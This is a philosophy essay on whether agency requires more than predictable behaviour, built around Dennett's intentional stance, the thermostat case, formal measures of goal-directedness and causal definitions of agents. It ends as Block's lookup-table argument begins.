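# Theories of agency that require more than behaviour

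## The behavioural test for agency and the ways of adding to it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives a general definition of an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and of agency as the exercise of that capacity. Taken broadly, this covers nearly everything, since acid acts on metal and the moon acts on the tides. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, which applies to people and presumably to dogs, but not to acid or the moon. A theory of agency is meant to explain which things are agents in this narrower sense and what makes them so.

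Some philosophers accept what we will call the behavioural criterion: a system is an agent if ascribing goals and beliefs to it gives good predictions of its actual and possible behaviour. Many philosophers think this criterion counts too many systems as agents, and some think it also excludes real agents, so they add requirements about what happens inside the system, where its goals come from, or what causes its movements. We will call any such requirement an added condition, meaning a condition for agency that a system's behaviour alone does not show it meets.

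### Two questions about agency

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), separates two problems that philosophers of action seldom distinguish. The problem of action is whether, in a given stretch of behaviour, the system is doing something or something is merely happening to it. For example, a person can raise a hand to greet a friend, or the hand can rise because an experimenter has stimulated the brain with a magnetic pulse. The problem of agenthood is whether the system as a whole can act at all.

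Whether a system is an agent is logically prior to which of its movements are actions, because a system that cannot act performs no actions. Philosophers have mostly skipped the first question because their examples were healthy adult humans, whose agency hardly anyone doubts. They went straight to sorting human movements into actions and mere movements. The first question becomes pressing with infants, machines and animals very different from us. Wong adds that nobody can answer it without some idea of which parts of a system's ordinary behaviour would be actions if it were an agent. Still, it is often easier to judge that a system is an agent than to judge whether one of its movements is an action. An observer may be quite sure that a cat is an agent without knowing whether a particular flick of its tail is an action.

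The behavioural criterion is an answer to the problem of agenthood. Some of the conditions that philosophers add to it, especially those about the causes of movement, were first proposed as answers to a different problem, the problem of action.

### The intentional stance

The best-known source of the criterion is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes a strategy for predicting things called the intentional stance. The predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a working rule, the predictor credits it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. The predictor then works out what it ought to want, starting with basics such as survival, food and the absence of pain, and predicts that it will do whatever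 would further those goals if those beliefs were true. The predictor can also attribute false beliefs and peculiar desires, but each needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the agent had good reason to trust.

Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore its make-up and assume that it will work as it is supposed to. Almost anyone can say when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is full of liquid helium, we need physics to predict what it will do. The intentional stance is most useful when both of these strategies are too laborious. A chess player whose opponent has dozens of legal moves can set nearly all of them aside by asking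 what someone who wanted to win would do.

Dennett goes beyond this advice about prediction and claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. His thesis is about believers, but Wong reads it as a test for agents as well. The reading is natural, because most philosophers use "agent" to mean roughly a system that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants.

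Dennett argues that the test excludes objects such as the lectern in a lecture hall, because attributing beliefs and desires to a lectern gives us no predictive power we lacked before. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would stay put, and we chose the belief and desire to match.

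McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, model a system that receives inputs and produces outputs step by step. An interpreter ascribes to it a goal and a picture of its environment. This interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the probability, in that environment, that the goal is achieved at least once. They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the goal will be achieved whatever the system does. Most systems have many permissible interpretations. Because every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs, the behavioural test must rely entirely on the demand for extra predictive power to distinguish agents from other systems.

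### Whether the patterns are really there

The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged Dennett on whether this extra predictive power depends on who is predicting. He imagined Martians who can predict human beings particle by particle, without the intentional stance. If believing is a matter of being usefully treated as a believer, humans seem to have beliefs relative to each other but not relative to the Martians. Dennett answers that the decision to adopt the stance is free, but its success or failure is an objective fact. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motion of the broker's fingers. But they have missed something about the world unless they also see that countless other motions would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

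Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) makes this idea precise with a printed frame of 900 dots that form five black bars on white, spoiled to some degree by random specks. A sender could transmit the frame dot by dot, using 900 bits, or transmit the rule (ten black, ten white, and so on) with a list of exceptions, which is much shorter if there are few specks. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. As the number of specks increases, the list of exceptions grows until the rule and its exceptions are no shorter than the dot-by-dot list, and the pattern no longer exists.

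His second illustration is closer to agency. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours that are on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Mathematicians have shown that one could build a working computer out of such cells, and that computer could play chess. Dennett points out that predicting the chess-playing configuration from the rule alone would mean tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, while someone who recognises a chess player need only work out white's best move. That prediction can fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine in mid-game, but it takes enormously less calculation, and this saving does not depend on anyone's taste.

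Dennett accepts that two interpreters, Brown and Jones, may ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman, Ella. Each predicts her behaviour well over the long run and dismisses some failures as noise, yet they may disagree even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that both patterns are real and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one interpreter right. This matters little for whether Ella is an agent, because Brown and Jones agree that she is. It matters much more for any theory that requires an agent to have one particular goal in mind.

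### How much behaviour counts

"Behaviour" can mean several things in the criterion, and how strong the test is depends on which is meant. Suppose a dog trots to the kitchen at six every evening, and its owner says it does this because it wants its dinner and believes the bowl is there.

On the weakest version only the observed record matters: fifty evenings, fifty trips. A clockwork toy with a timer could match that record exactly.

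A stronger version considers all of the system's dispositions, including what it would do in circumstances that may never arise. If the bowl were in the hall, the dog would go to the hall, but the toy would still roll into the kitchen. McGregor and colleagues build this version into their model by assuming a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, over any number of trials. The stronger version is a claim about what agency consists in. People who want to apply it have to work from samples, because no actual observer knows all of a system's possible responses.

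One good way of sampling is to change the surroundings deliberately. The owner can move the bowl while the dog watches, or shut the kitchen door. This reveals only dispositions the dog already had, but it picks out the ones that bear most directly on the ascription, because if the dog is after the food, it should try another route when the usual one is blocked. A criterion that requires this sort of adjustment is stricter in practice than one that requires only good prediction overall, since a system may be highly predictable most of the time and yet carry on uselessly once its movements stop having their usual effects.

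All these versions have two attractions. First, nobody needs to open the system up. Wong compares the person applying a behavioural test to a field biologist, or to an anthropologist first meeting an unknown people, who can watch and interact with their subjects but cannot examine their inner workings. Second, the test does not favour human anatomy. Dennett applies the intentional stance to birds, fish and spiders, and even to a clam that keeps its shell shut until the danger has passed. Alan Turing's earlier behavioural test of whether a machine's conversation can pass for a person's is narrower because it uses human performance as the standard, and as Wong says, there may be agents that behave nothing like us.

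### The moving shapes

The general worry about behavioural tests is that people see agents where there are none. The classic evidence comes from an experiment at Smith College, reported in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They moved the cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

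They asked a first group of 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". All the others wrote about living creatures, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In one, two men fight over a girl, and the loser smashes up his own room in a rage. A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bullying, bad-tempered or something close to it. This is striking agreement about character, but it doesn't measure how readily people see shapes as persons, because the group had been told to see them that way. The same limitation applies to a third group of 44, who saw the film backwards and answered questions about what kind of person each shape was. All but two described human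 actions, though their stories varied far more.

Dennett's criterion for agency is predictive success, not whether people find it natural to see a thing as an agent. A viewer who took the large triangle for a bully could have guessed fairly well what it would do next, so the cardboard does rather well if only its observed movements count. It fails if the test also covers what it would have done in other circumstances. If someone had propped the flap open halfway through, the triangle would have lain where it was until a hand moved it. The film showed a pattern of pursuit and escape, but the goals behind it belonged to the people who arranged the pieces. The experiment is therefore a good reason to give up the weakest version of the behavioural test, but not the stronger ones.

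### Looking inside

Wong grants that strict behavioural conditions might curb over-attribution but thinks there is a deeper problem about what the ascription rests on. The alternative is an architectural approach, which Wong likens to the work of a physiologist. The theorist starts from systems that are agents if anything is, finds out how they are organised, and extrapolates to other cases. This approach has led to widely different accounts of agency. Many philosophers think a faculty of reason is crucial. Physiologists look for central control of the whole body, as opposed to local reflexes, and the philosopher Tyler Burge extends something like that idea to certain single-celled organisms. Others require a living or lifelike system that keeps itself going.

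The standing objection to adding requirements beyond behaviour is that it is chauvinistic, because anyone who begins with healthy adult humans is liable to mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement on agents in general. Wong notes that the prevailing view used to be that action requires reasons and reasons require language, which excludes all non-human animals. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, makes the related complaint that starting from intentional human action makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. To exclude an unfamiliar kind of organisation, the architectural theorist needs an argument that it could not support agency, not just a list of its differences from the human case.

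Wong nevertheless thinks that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is an agent. Wong argues that if a system passed even a strict behavioural test, but investigators then discovered that nothing inside it could plausibly ground the ascription of agency, we would surely withdraw the ascription. Wong concludes that any sound verdict must draw on both the system's behaviour and its internal workings.

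Most people would probably withdraw the ascription of agency, but the argument supports an added condition only if they should do so even when every disposition stays exactly the same. If a mechanic opened a talking doll that had answered every question sensibly and found a tape recorder, the mechanic would stop treating the doll as an agent partly because it was bound to fail the next unexpected question. That discovery concerns the doll's dispositions, so a defender of the behavioural criterion can welcome it. It is also unclear what would count as a plausible ground. Dennett maintains that a system versatile enough to pass the test in a wide range of surroundings must have an internal organisation that meets very demanding requirements, so something in it will count as a representation. Wong's critic can therefore ask what more a plausible ground would have to include, and too specific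 an answer would again invite the charge of chauvinism.

### Two views of mental states

This disagreement reflects an older one about what beliefs and goals are. Instrumentalists hold that to have them is to show the right pattern of behaviour. Realists hold that having them requires particular internal states, which they usually describe as representations. A representation stands for something and can be right or wrong about it, as a belief can, or fulfilled or unfulfilled, as a desire can. Dennett compares having a belief, on the realist view, to being infected with a virus. Observers may guess well from the symptoms, but whether the virus is there is a fact about the inside of the patient. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was a realist who held that beliefs are formulae written in the brain in a language of thought.

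Dennett is hard to classify as an instrumentalist or a realist, and he ends the 1991 paper by declining to say which he is. He insists that the patterns are objective, and in 1981 he even expected some version of the language of thought to prove correct. But he treats that as a separate empirical hypothesis, so doubting it gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs. On what agency requires, he agrees with the instrumentalists, since he does not require any particular kind of inner state.

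A parallel distinction applies to the pursuit of ends, in terms taken from Shea's *Representation and Agency*. A system is outcome-directed if it reliably brings about some outcome across varied conditions, however it does so. It is goal-directed if it brings the outcome about because it represents that outcome and uses the representation to choose what to do. Sweating helps keep the human body near 37 degrees in all sorts of weather, and we can explain this without supposing that the sweat glands represent that temperature. A person who opens a window to cool down, by contrast, has a cooler room in mind. Both processes serve the same end, and a short record of room and body temperatures might not be enough to distinguish them.

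### What an addition does to the test

For a philosopher who thinks the behavioural test for agency is inadequate, the most conservative option is to keep it and add another requirement, so that a system must pass the test and also, say, have the right causal history. This removes false positives, but any real agent that the test wrongly excluded stays excluded.

A more radical option is to replace the behavioural test and define agency by internal organisation, treating behaviour only as evidence of it. On this view, a paralysed person who can form plans but cannot carry them out may be an agent despite having almost no behaviour to predict. However, behavioural evidence can be inconclusive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists ascribe representations to an animal when doing so best explains what it does, but the philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that an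 explanation by desires sometimes has an equally good rival that appeals only to drives, which need not represent anything. In such cases, a defender of this view has to look inside the animal or leave the question open.

A theory can also treat the added feature as a matter of degree. A system then has more or less agency depending on, for example, how elaborately it represents its goals, and a system that lacks the feature is less of an agent but still an agent. A related view applies the demanding conditions only to intentional agency and allows simpler kinds of agency that involve no representations at all. Either way, an argument that a feature increases agency may not show that agency requires it. Comparing two agents is enough to show that representing a goal makes something more of an agent, but to show that agency requires such representation, one has to find a system that lacks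 it, passes the behavioural test in its strongest form, and still is not an agent.

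## The thermostat: must a system respond to what its actions do?

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools to, say, 19 degrees, the strip touches a contact and completes the circuit that runs the heater. The heater warms the room, the strip bends back, and at 21 degrees the circuit breaks. Engineers call this negative feedback, which means that a device's output moves the quantity controlling the device back towards its target.

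The thermostat does well on a weak behavioural test. If we ascribe to it a desire to keep the room at about 20 degrees, and beliefs about whether the room is too cold or too warm, we can predict that the heater will come on soon after someone opens a window in January and stay off when thirty guests arrive for a party. Unlike the clockwork toy, which rolls into the kitchen at six wherever the bowl is, the thermostat adjusts to its surroundings. It is less clear that it passes Dennett's own test, because he asks what the ascription adds. Someone who knows only that the heater comes on at 19 degrees can make the same predictions just as easily from the design stance.

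Few people would call a thermostat an agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, use it to argue that behaviour alone is an inadequate guide to agency, because a thermostat cannot evaluate alternatives and "merely reacts". But a person who puts on a coat in the cold is reacting too, so we need to know what the thermostat's reaction lacks. One suggestion is that the thermostat responds to the temperature but not to how its own switching changes the temperature. For example, if the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would leave it running.

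### Purpose as feedback

The modern debate began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The three wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again, without supposing that a future goal causes present behaviour. They proposed studying an object only through its inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal structure, so their account is behavioural.

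They start with active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone's behaviour is not active, because its energy comes from the throw. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose in this sense. A clock does not, although people build clocks for a purpose, because it does not move towards any particular final condition.

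Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is too quick to qualify, since nerve impulses would not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and out to the muscles. A cat chasing a mouse corrects its errors and also runs towards where the mouse is going to be. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it. The thermostat belongs with the amoeba, if we stretch the definition a little to count a room temperature as a goal.

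Their most striking evidence comes from faulty feedback. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback would overshoot its target in the same way. The comparison makes it plausible that feedback guides voluntary movement, but gives no reason to think that everything guided by feedback has a purpose.

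The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He points out that the three count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a static object is behaving if other things move around it. They also never define "correlation", which he takes to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, the definition of purpose excludes very little. A clock that runs down at midnight has reached a final condition correlated in time with midnight, so even their own example of a purposeless machine seems to have a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the paper.

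Requiring feedback excludes the clock, which does nothing to correct its course towards midnight, but it doesn't rescue the definition. Taylor observes that one can describe negative feedback without mentioning a goal, by saying that the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. To call a deviation an error, we must already have decided what the system is aiming at, and we can't just pick the temperature at which the room settles. With a weak heater in a hard winter, the room may settle at 15 degrees with the heater running day and night, and nobody would say that the thermostat is trying to keep it at 15.

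### The missing mouse

In "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a problem that better definitions of feedback would not solve. A cat may crouch for an hour in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. Since there is no mouse, the cat cannot reach a correlation with one or receive corrective signals from one. If purpose is a relation between a system and an actual object, the cat has no purpose.

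A behaviourist can appeal instead to what the cat would do. Even when the hole is empty, it is true that the cat would pounce if a mouse came out. This is an improvement, but the cat would also pounce on a vole or a ball of wool, so we cannot tell from these dispositions which of the three it is waiting for.

Two books published in 1976 offered different solutions. In *Teleological Explanations*, Larry Wright proposed that a system does something for the sake of an outcome if doing it tends to bring about that outcome, and the system does it because of that tendency. On this account, the cat can be waiting for the sake of catching a mouse even if the mousehole is empty, because waiting at mouseholes tends to lead to catching mice and the cat waits because of that tendency.

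The thermostat meets Wright's second clause only if we count the reasons for its design among the causes of its switching. Closing the circuit tends to warm the room, but the strip touches the contact because it is cold, and it would do so even if closing the circuit tended to cool the room. The tendency to warm the room does explain why someone wired the contact that way round.

Wright's account has more trouble with hopeless projects. An alchemist heats lead to obtain the philosopher's stone, but nothing tends to produce the stone. Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology* handles this case better. For Woodfield, behaviour has a goal when an internal state with that goal as its content produces the behaviour, and a desire can be for something that doesn't exist. He extended talk of goals by analogy to machines in which some inner state plays a role like that of a desire.

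The difficulty is that we now need to know what gives an inner state its content. Turning the thermostat's dial to 20 moves the contact, so the strip has to bend further to reach it. Perhaps the position of the contact stands for 20 degrees. Or perhaps it is just one of the physical conditions that determine when the circuit closes, and only the number printed on the dial for human readers stands for a temperature.

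### Dennett's series of thermostats

Dennett thinks it is a mistake to look for the point at which content begins. In *True Believers* he is willing to credit a simple thermostat with a few beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He concedes that little ties these beliefs to rooms and boilers. Someone could attach the same mechanism to other inputs and outputs to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

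Dennett then imagines improving the device bit by bit, giving it several ways of detecting the temperature, including an eye that can spot shivering occupants, and several ways of acting on what it detects. Each new connection makes it harder to move the device into different surroundings without its behaviour revealing the change, so its states become more definitely about the room. He concludes that the thermostat differs from people in degree, because there is no stage at which a mere mechanism turns into a believer.

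This is a good answer to anyone who demands a sharp boundary, but it does not show that the simplest thermostat has beliefs. Adding grains one at a time can produce a heap without any moment at which it becomes one, yet a single grain is not a very small heap. The series also changes several things at once. The improved thermostat has more senses and more possible actions, and it may be able to discover that its boiler has stopped working. An engineer could add that last ability alone, so we can ask how much of our willingness to ascribe goals depends on it.

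### A number for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how well we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is pursuing a given goal. The system doesn't have to represent the goal, so in our terms MEG measures outcome-directedness.

The calculation starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A system that pursues a goal may be more or less good at it. So for every attainable level of average success, the method finds the policy that reaches that level while being as random as possible in other respects. This avoids building in assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The method then picks whichever of these policies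 best predicts what the system really does, and subtracts the score that pure guessing would earn:

MEG(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and the maximum is over the as-random-as-possible policies π*. D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

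Suppose a thermostat makes one decision. The room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm, "on" warms it, and "off" lets it cool. Utility is +1 if the temperature moves towards the setting and −1 if it moves away. Each policy π* chooses the right action with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β stands for competence. Letting β go to infinity best predicts a thermostat that is always right, and gives its actual choice a probability of 1. The score is log 1 − log ½, or 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two options.

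If a faulty thermostat is right 80% of the time, the policy that best predicts it is also right 80% of the time, with β = log 2. The average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, about −0.50, and subtracting log 0.5, about −0.69, gives a score of 0.19. A thermostat that switches at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues get the same figures for a mouse that goes left or right in search of cheese.

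The score adds up over decisions, so an ordinary thermostat that makes one perfect choice a minute could reach about 1,000 in a day, far more than a mouse that finds its cheese in one move. This is not a problem if the score represents the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. But they also present the measure as suiting Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees. Dennett ranks systems by the number and variety of their connections to the world, which a thermostat does not increase by running for another day.

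Disconnecting the heater leaves the thermostat clicking exactly as before, but its goal-directedness score drops from 0.69 to 0. No policy now does better than any other, so the thermostat's behaviour can be compared only with a completely random policy, which predicts it no better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that any system has zero goal-directedness towards a utility function it cannot affect.

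Next, reverse the heater, so that "on" cools the room and "off" warms it. The thermostat is now wrong every time, and its score is 0.69 again. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the worst possible policy scores as high as the best, because neither is likely to be an accident. They suggest that one could make the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance. That helps if we already know the goal. If we instead calculate which utility function fits best, the result will be a preference for uncomfortable rooms, and the thermostat will appear to pursue that goal perfectly.

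### No cheese, a stone and too many goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, remove the cheese from the example of the mouse in the maze, which makes it a variant of Scheffler's cat. Every strategy is then as good as every other. They argue that the definition is therefore too permissive, because it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

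They acknowledge in a footnote that the measure gives the mouse a score of 0. They reply that 0 is also the highest score available in an empty maze, so all behaviours are equally directed towards cheese. This is unconvincing, because random behaviour scores 0 in any maze, and that score indicates no evidence of a goal. The opposite complaint is better, because a mouse that searches every corner for cheese gets the same score as one that wanders aimlessly, although only the first seems to want cheese.

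MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a lack of evidence for a goal does not mean that there is no goal. That defends the score as a measure, but not as a definition of having a goal. One could also calculate the score over a range of mazes, some with cheese, and the searching mouse would then score higher than the wanderer. This falls back on dispositions again, and it works for mice and cats because experimenters can supply the missing object, but it fails for the alchemist because nobody can supply a philosopher's stone.

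In another example, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move, so its optimal behaviour is the same as its random behaviour. The measure handles this case, since a thing with only one option can score at most log 1, which is 0. They accept that the result about goals a system cannot affect may already cover it. They then bring back the mouse, which can move, and replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows it whichever way it turns. The score now depends on how we describe the outcome, because the mouse can affect its route into the hole but not whether it ends up there.

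Rajcic and Søgaard's most serious difficulty is how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could not eat it until tomorrow? They see no general way to distinguish a system directed at one goal from one directed at the same goal with a further detail added.

An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the problem. They computed optimal policies for a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a rewarded region of one to four squares. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one rewarded square to 16.8 with three, because success is weaker evidence of aiming when more policies do well. When the utility function was selected as part of the calculation, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every region size. The optimal policy heads for the nearest rewarded squares,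 so it appears to be aimed only at those, even though all the rewarded squares carry the same reward.

We may likewise say that the thermostat aims at 20 degrees in the room, at 20 degrees in its metal strip, or at the comfort of the people in the room. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision is connected to a later variable only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the later one. Heat reaches both the strip and the occupants through the air of the room, so neither can score higher than the room temperature. Yet if someone holds a candle under the strip, the heater stays off while the room freezes. This suggests that the device was regulating the strip's temperature all along, and the room's only as a side effect.

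Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from such difficulties that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues already list the dependence on chosen variables among the limitations of their method. But the candle shows that an intervention can settle some of these choices. Under ordinary conditions the room and the strip are at the same temperature, so readings cannot separate them, but a single intervention can.

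### Rewiring the heater

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) base their definition of an agent on deliberate interference. In *Discovering Agents*, they propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. One of their examples is a rock that happens to be the right size and in the right place to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

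Kenton and colleagues express the definition with causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the thermostat, arrows run from the starting temperature to the switch, from the switch to the heat output, and from the heat output to the later temperature. Another arrow runs directly from the starting temperature to the later temperature. They also give each variable a mechanism, which is a second variable that specifies how the first depends on its causes. The switch's mechanism is the rule "on when cold, off when warm", and the heat output's mechanism is the heater's wiring. Whether the switch belongs to an agent depends on whether there is an arrow from the wiring to the rule.

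Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It slides in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse does best by choosing right. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it does best by choosing left, and a mouse that can learn from repeated trials will switch. This reveals an arrow from the mechanism of the ice to the mouse's decision rule. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to care about the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

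If the heater were rewired so that "on" cooled the room, the thermostat would still follow the same rule. The strip would keep the circuit closed, and the room would keep getting colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that an existing thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater worked this way, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so this larger system is an agent on their definition. They regard it as an insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

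The verdict matches the divided answer that Wright's condition gave, and it usefully makes us specify which system we are asking about. But it is less impressive because the creation process includes human designers, who are already agents. A hammer together with a blacksmith also adapts when nails change, and we learn nothing about hammers from this. The idea has more force when the maker is not an agent. In an online post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of a species that evolves warmer fur, much as a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

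That post also treats adaptation as a matter of degree, since systems differ in how quickly and effectively they adapt and in the range of changes they can adapt to. It ranks a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as slightly agentic, whereas Kenton and colleagues don't count the fixed device as an agent at all. The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the ranking also counts a system's options and its influence on the world, and a thermostat has a little of both.

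MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition depends on an unexplained distinction between mechanisms and ordinary variables. Whether a given model of a mouse contains an agent depends on whether we label certain variables as mechanisms. The same problem arises with the thermostat. Turning the heat on makes a room more comfortable when it is too cold and less comfortable when it is too warm. If we treat the starting temperature as part of the mechanism that links heat to comfort, then the thermostat does adjust to what its actions do every time it switches.

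But Kenton and colleagues have a second requirement that rules out this reading. An agent's rule should stop responding to such changes once its decisions have no effects, since the agent then has nothing to gain by adjusting. A disconnected thermostat keeps switching with the temperature as before, so its response was never due to what switching would achieve. I think this is the best explanation of what "merely reacts" was meant to capture. However, it leaves the general distinction between mechanisms and other variables undefined, and the proof that the procedure correctly identifies agents assumes that only decisions respond in the required way.

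The condition is also surprisingly easy to satisfy. An engineer could add one circuit that detects whether the last few "on" commands warmed the room and reverses the rule if they cooled it, and another that leaves the switch alone if neither command has any effect. This self-correcting thermostat would keep working after the rewiring and would stop switching when disconnected. Kagan and colleagues divide systems into those without memory, those with memory but fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. Ordinary thermostats appear in the first two classes, and the self-correcting one would belong in the third. Kagan and colleagues consider membership in the third class necessary for agency but not sufficient, and the self-correcting thermostat is a good reason not to treat it as sufficient.

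### Whether this goes beyond behaviour

How a thermostat would respond to being rewired is one of its dispositions, and the strongest behavioural criterion already takes all of a system's dispositions into account. Kenton and colleagues' definition classifies two devices the same way if they respond identically to every possible sequence of inputs, however different they are inside. It therefore narrows the behavioural criterion by specifying which dispositions matter. To meet the definition, a system must change its rule when the effects of its actions change, given a fair chance to find out, and the new rule must serve the outcome it was pursuing before.

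The narrowing matters to an observer who has only records, because the ordinary and the self-correcting thermostat behave alike before the rewiring. Even years of readings from a working heater would not distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, which describes behaviour in the conditions the system normally meets. They suggest that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

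The definition does require more than behaviour if we include the process that created the system. A thermostat that came together by chance in a scrapyard could be identical to one made in a factory. The two would have the same dispositions, but only the factory thermostat would belong to a larger system that would have made it differently if heaters worked differently. Crediting the factory thermostat with that responsiveness relies on its history, which its behaviour does not reveal.

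Other researchers add a requirement about the system's internal workings. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) start from the definition of Kenton and colleagues and divide agency into three abilities: generating actions that serve an objective, representing how actions relate to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. They say a thermostat has a simple form of the first ability but lacks the other two. In their view, the physics of heating is implicit in the thermostat's design, but nothing in the device models it.

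The second ability may not be independent of the third. MacDermott and colleagues announce a result that adaptation requires an agent to have a causal model, which would let us infer something about an agent's internal states from its behaviour. The self-correcting thermostat fits this idea on a very small scale. Its extra circuit has one setting for "on warms the room" and another for "on cools the room", and for a few minutes after the rewiring it is in the wrong one. The setting is a representation by the usual definition, since it stands for something and can be wrong. But Woodfield asked for a representation of the temperature the room is supposed to reach, and the setting represents only what the switch does to the room.

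## The lookup-table machine: does it matter how behaviour is produced?

An engineer could build a copy of the self-correcting thermostat that behaves the same way but has no part that represents what the switch does to the room. Suppose the thermostat takes a reading once a minute, and each reading shows whether the room is too cold or too warm and whether it is warming or cooling. The engineer lists every possible sequence of readings and writes "on" or "off" beside each. With four possible readings, five minutes takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 entries. The list includes the sequences that would occur if someone had rewired the heater, and those entries reverse the switch. The copy would behave exactly like the original until the list ran out, though a list for one hour would need about 2 × 10^36 entries.

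In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, even when differences in that processing make no difference to the behaviour. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. His example is a machine that holds conversations.

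### From Turing's test to a capacity

Block begins with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The crudest behavioural definition equates intelligence with passing. This makes the test infallible, so we could never say that an intelligent machine failed because of a blown fuse or that a stupid one passed by luck. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), gives the extreme case of a machine that types random letters and happens to produce an hour of good answers. To allow for such errors, Block revises the definition so that intelligence is a disposition to pass the test, and a single result is only evidence of it.

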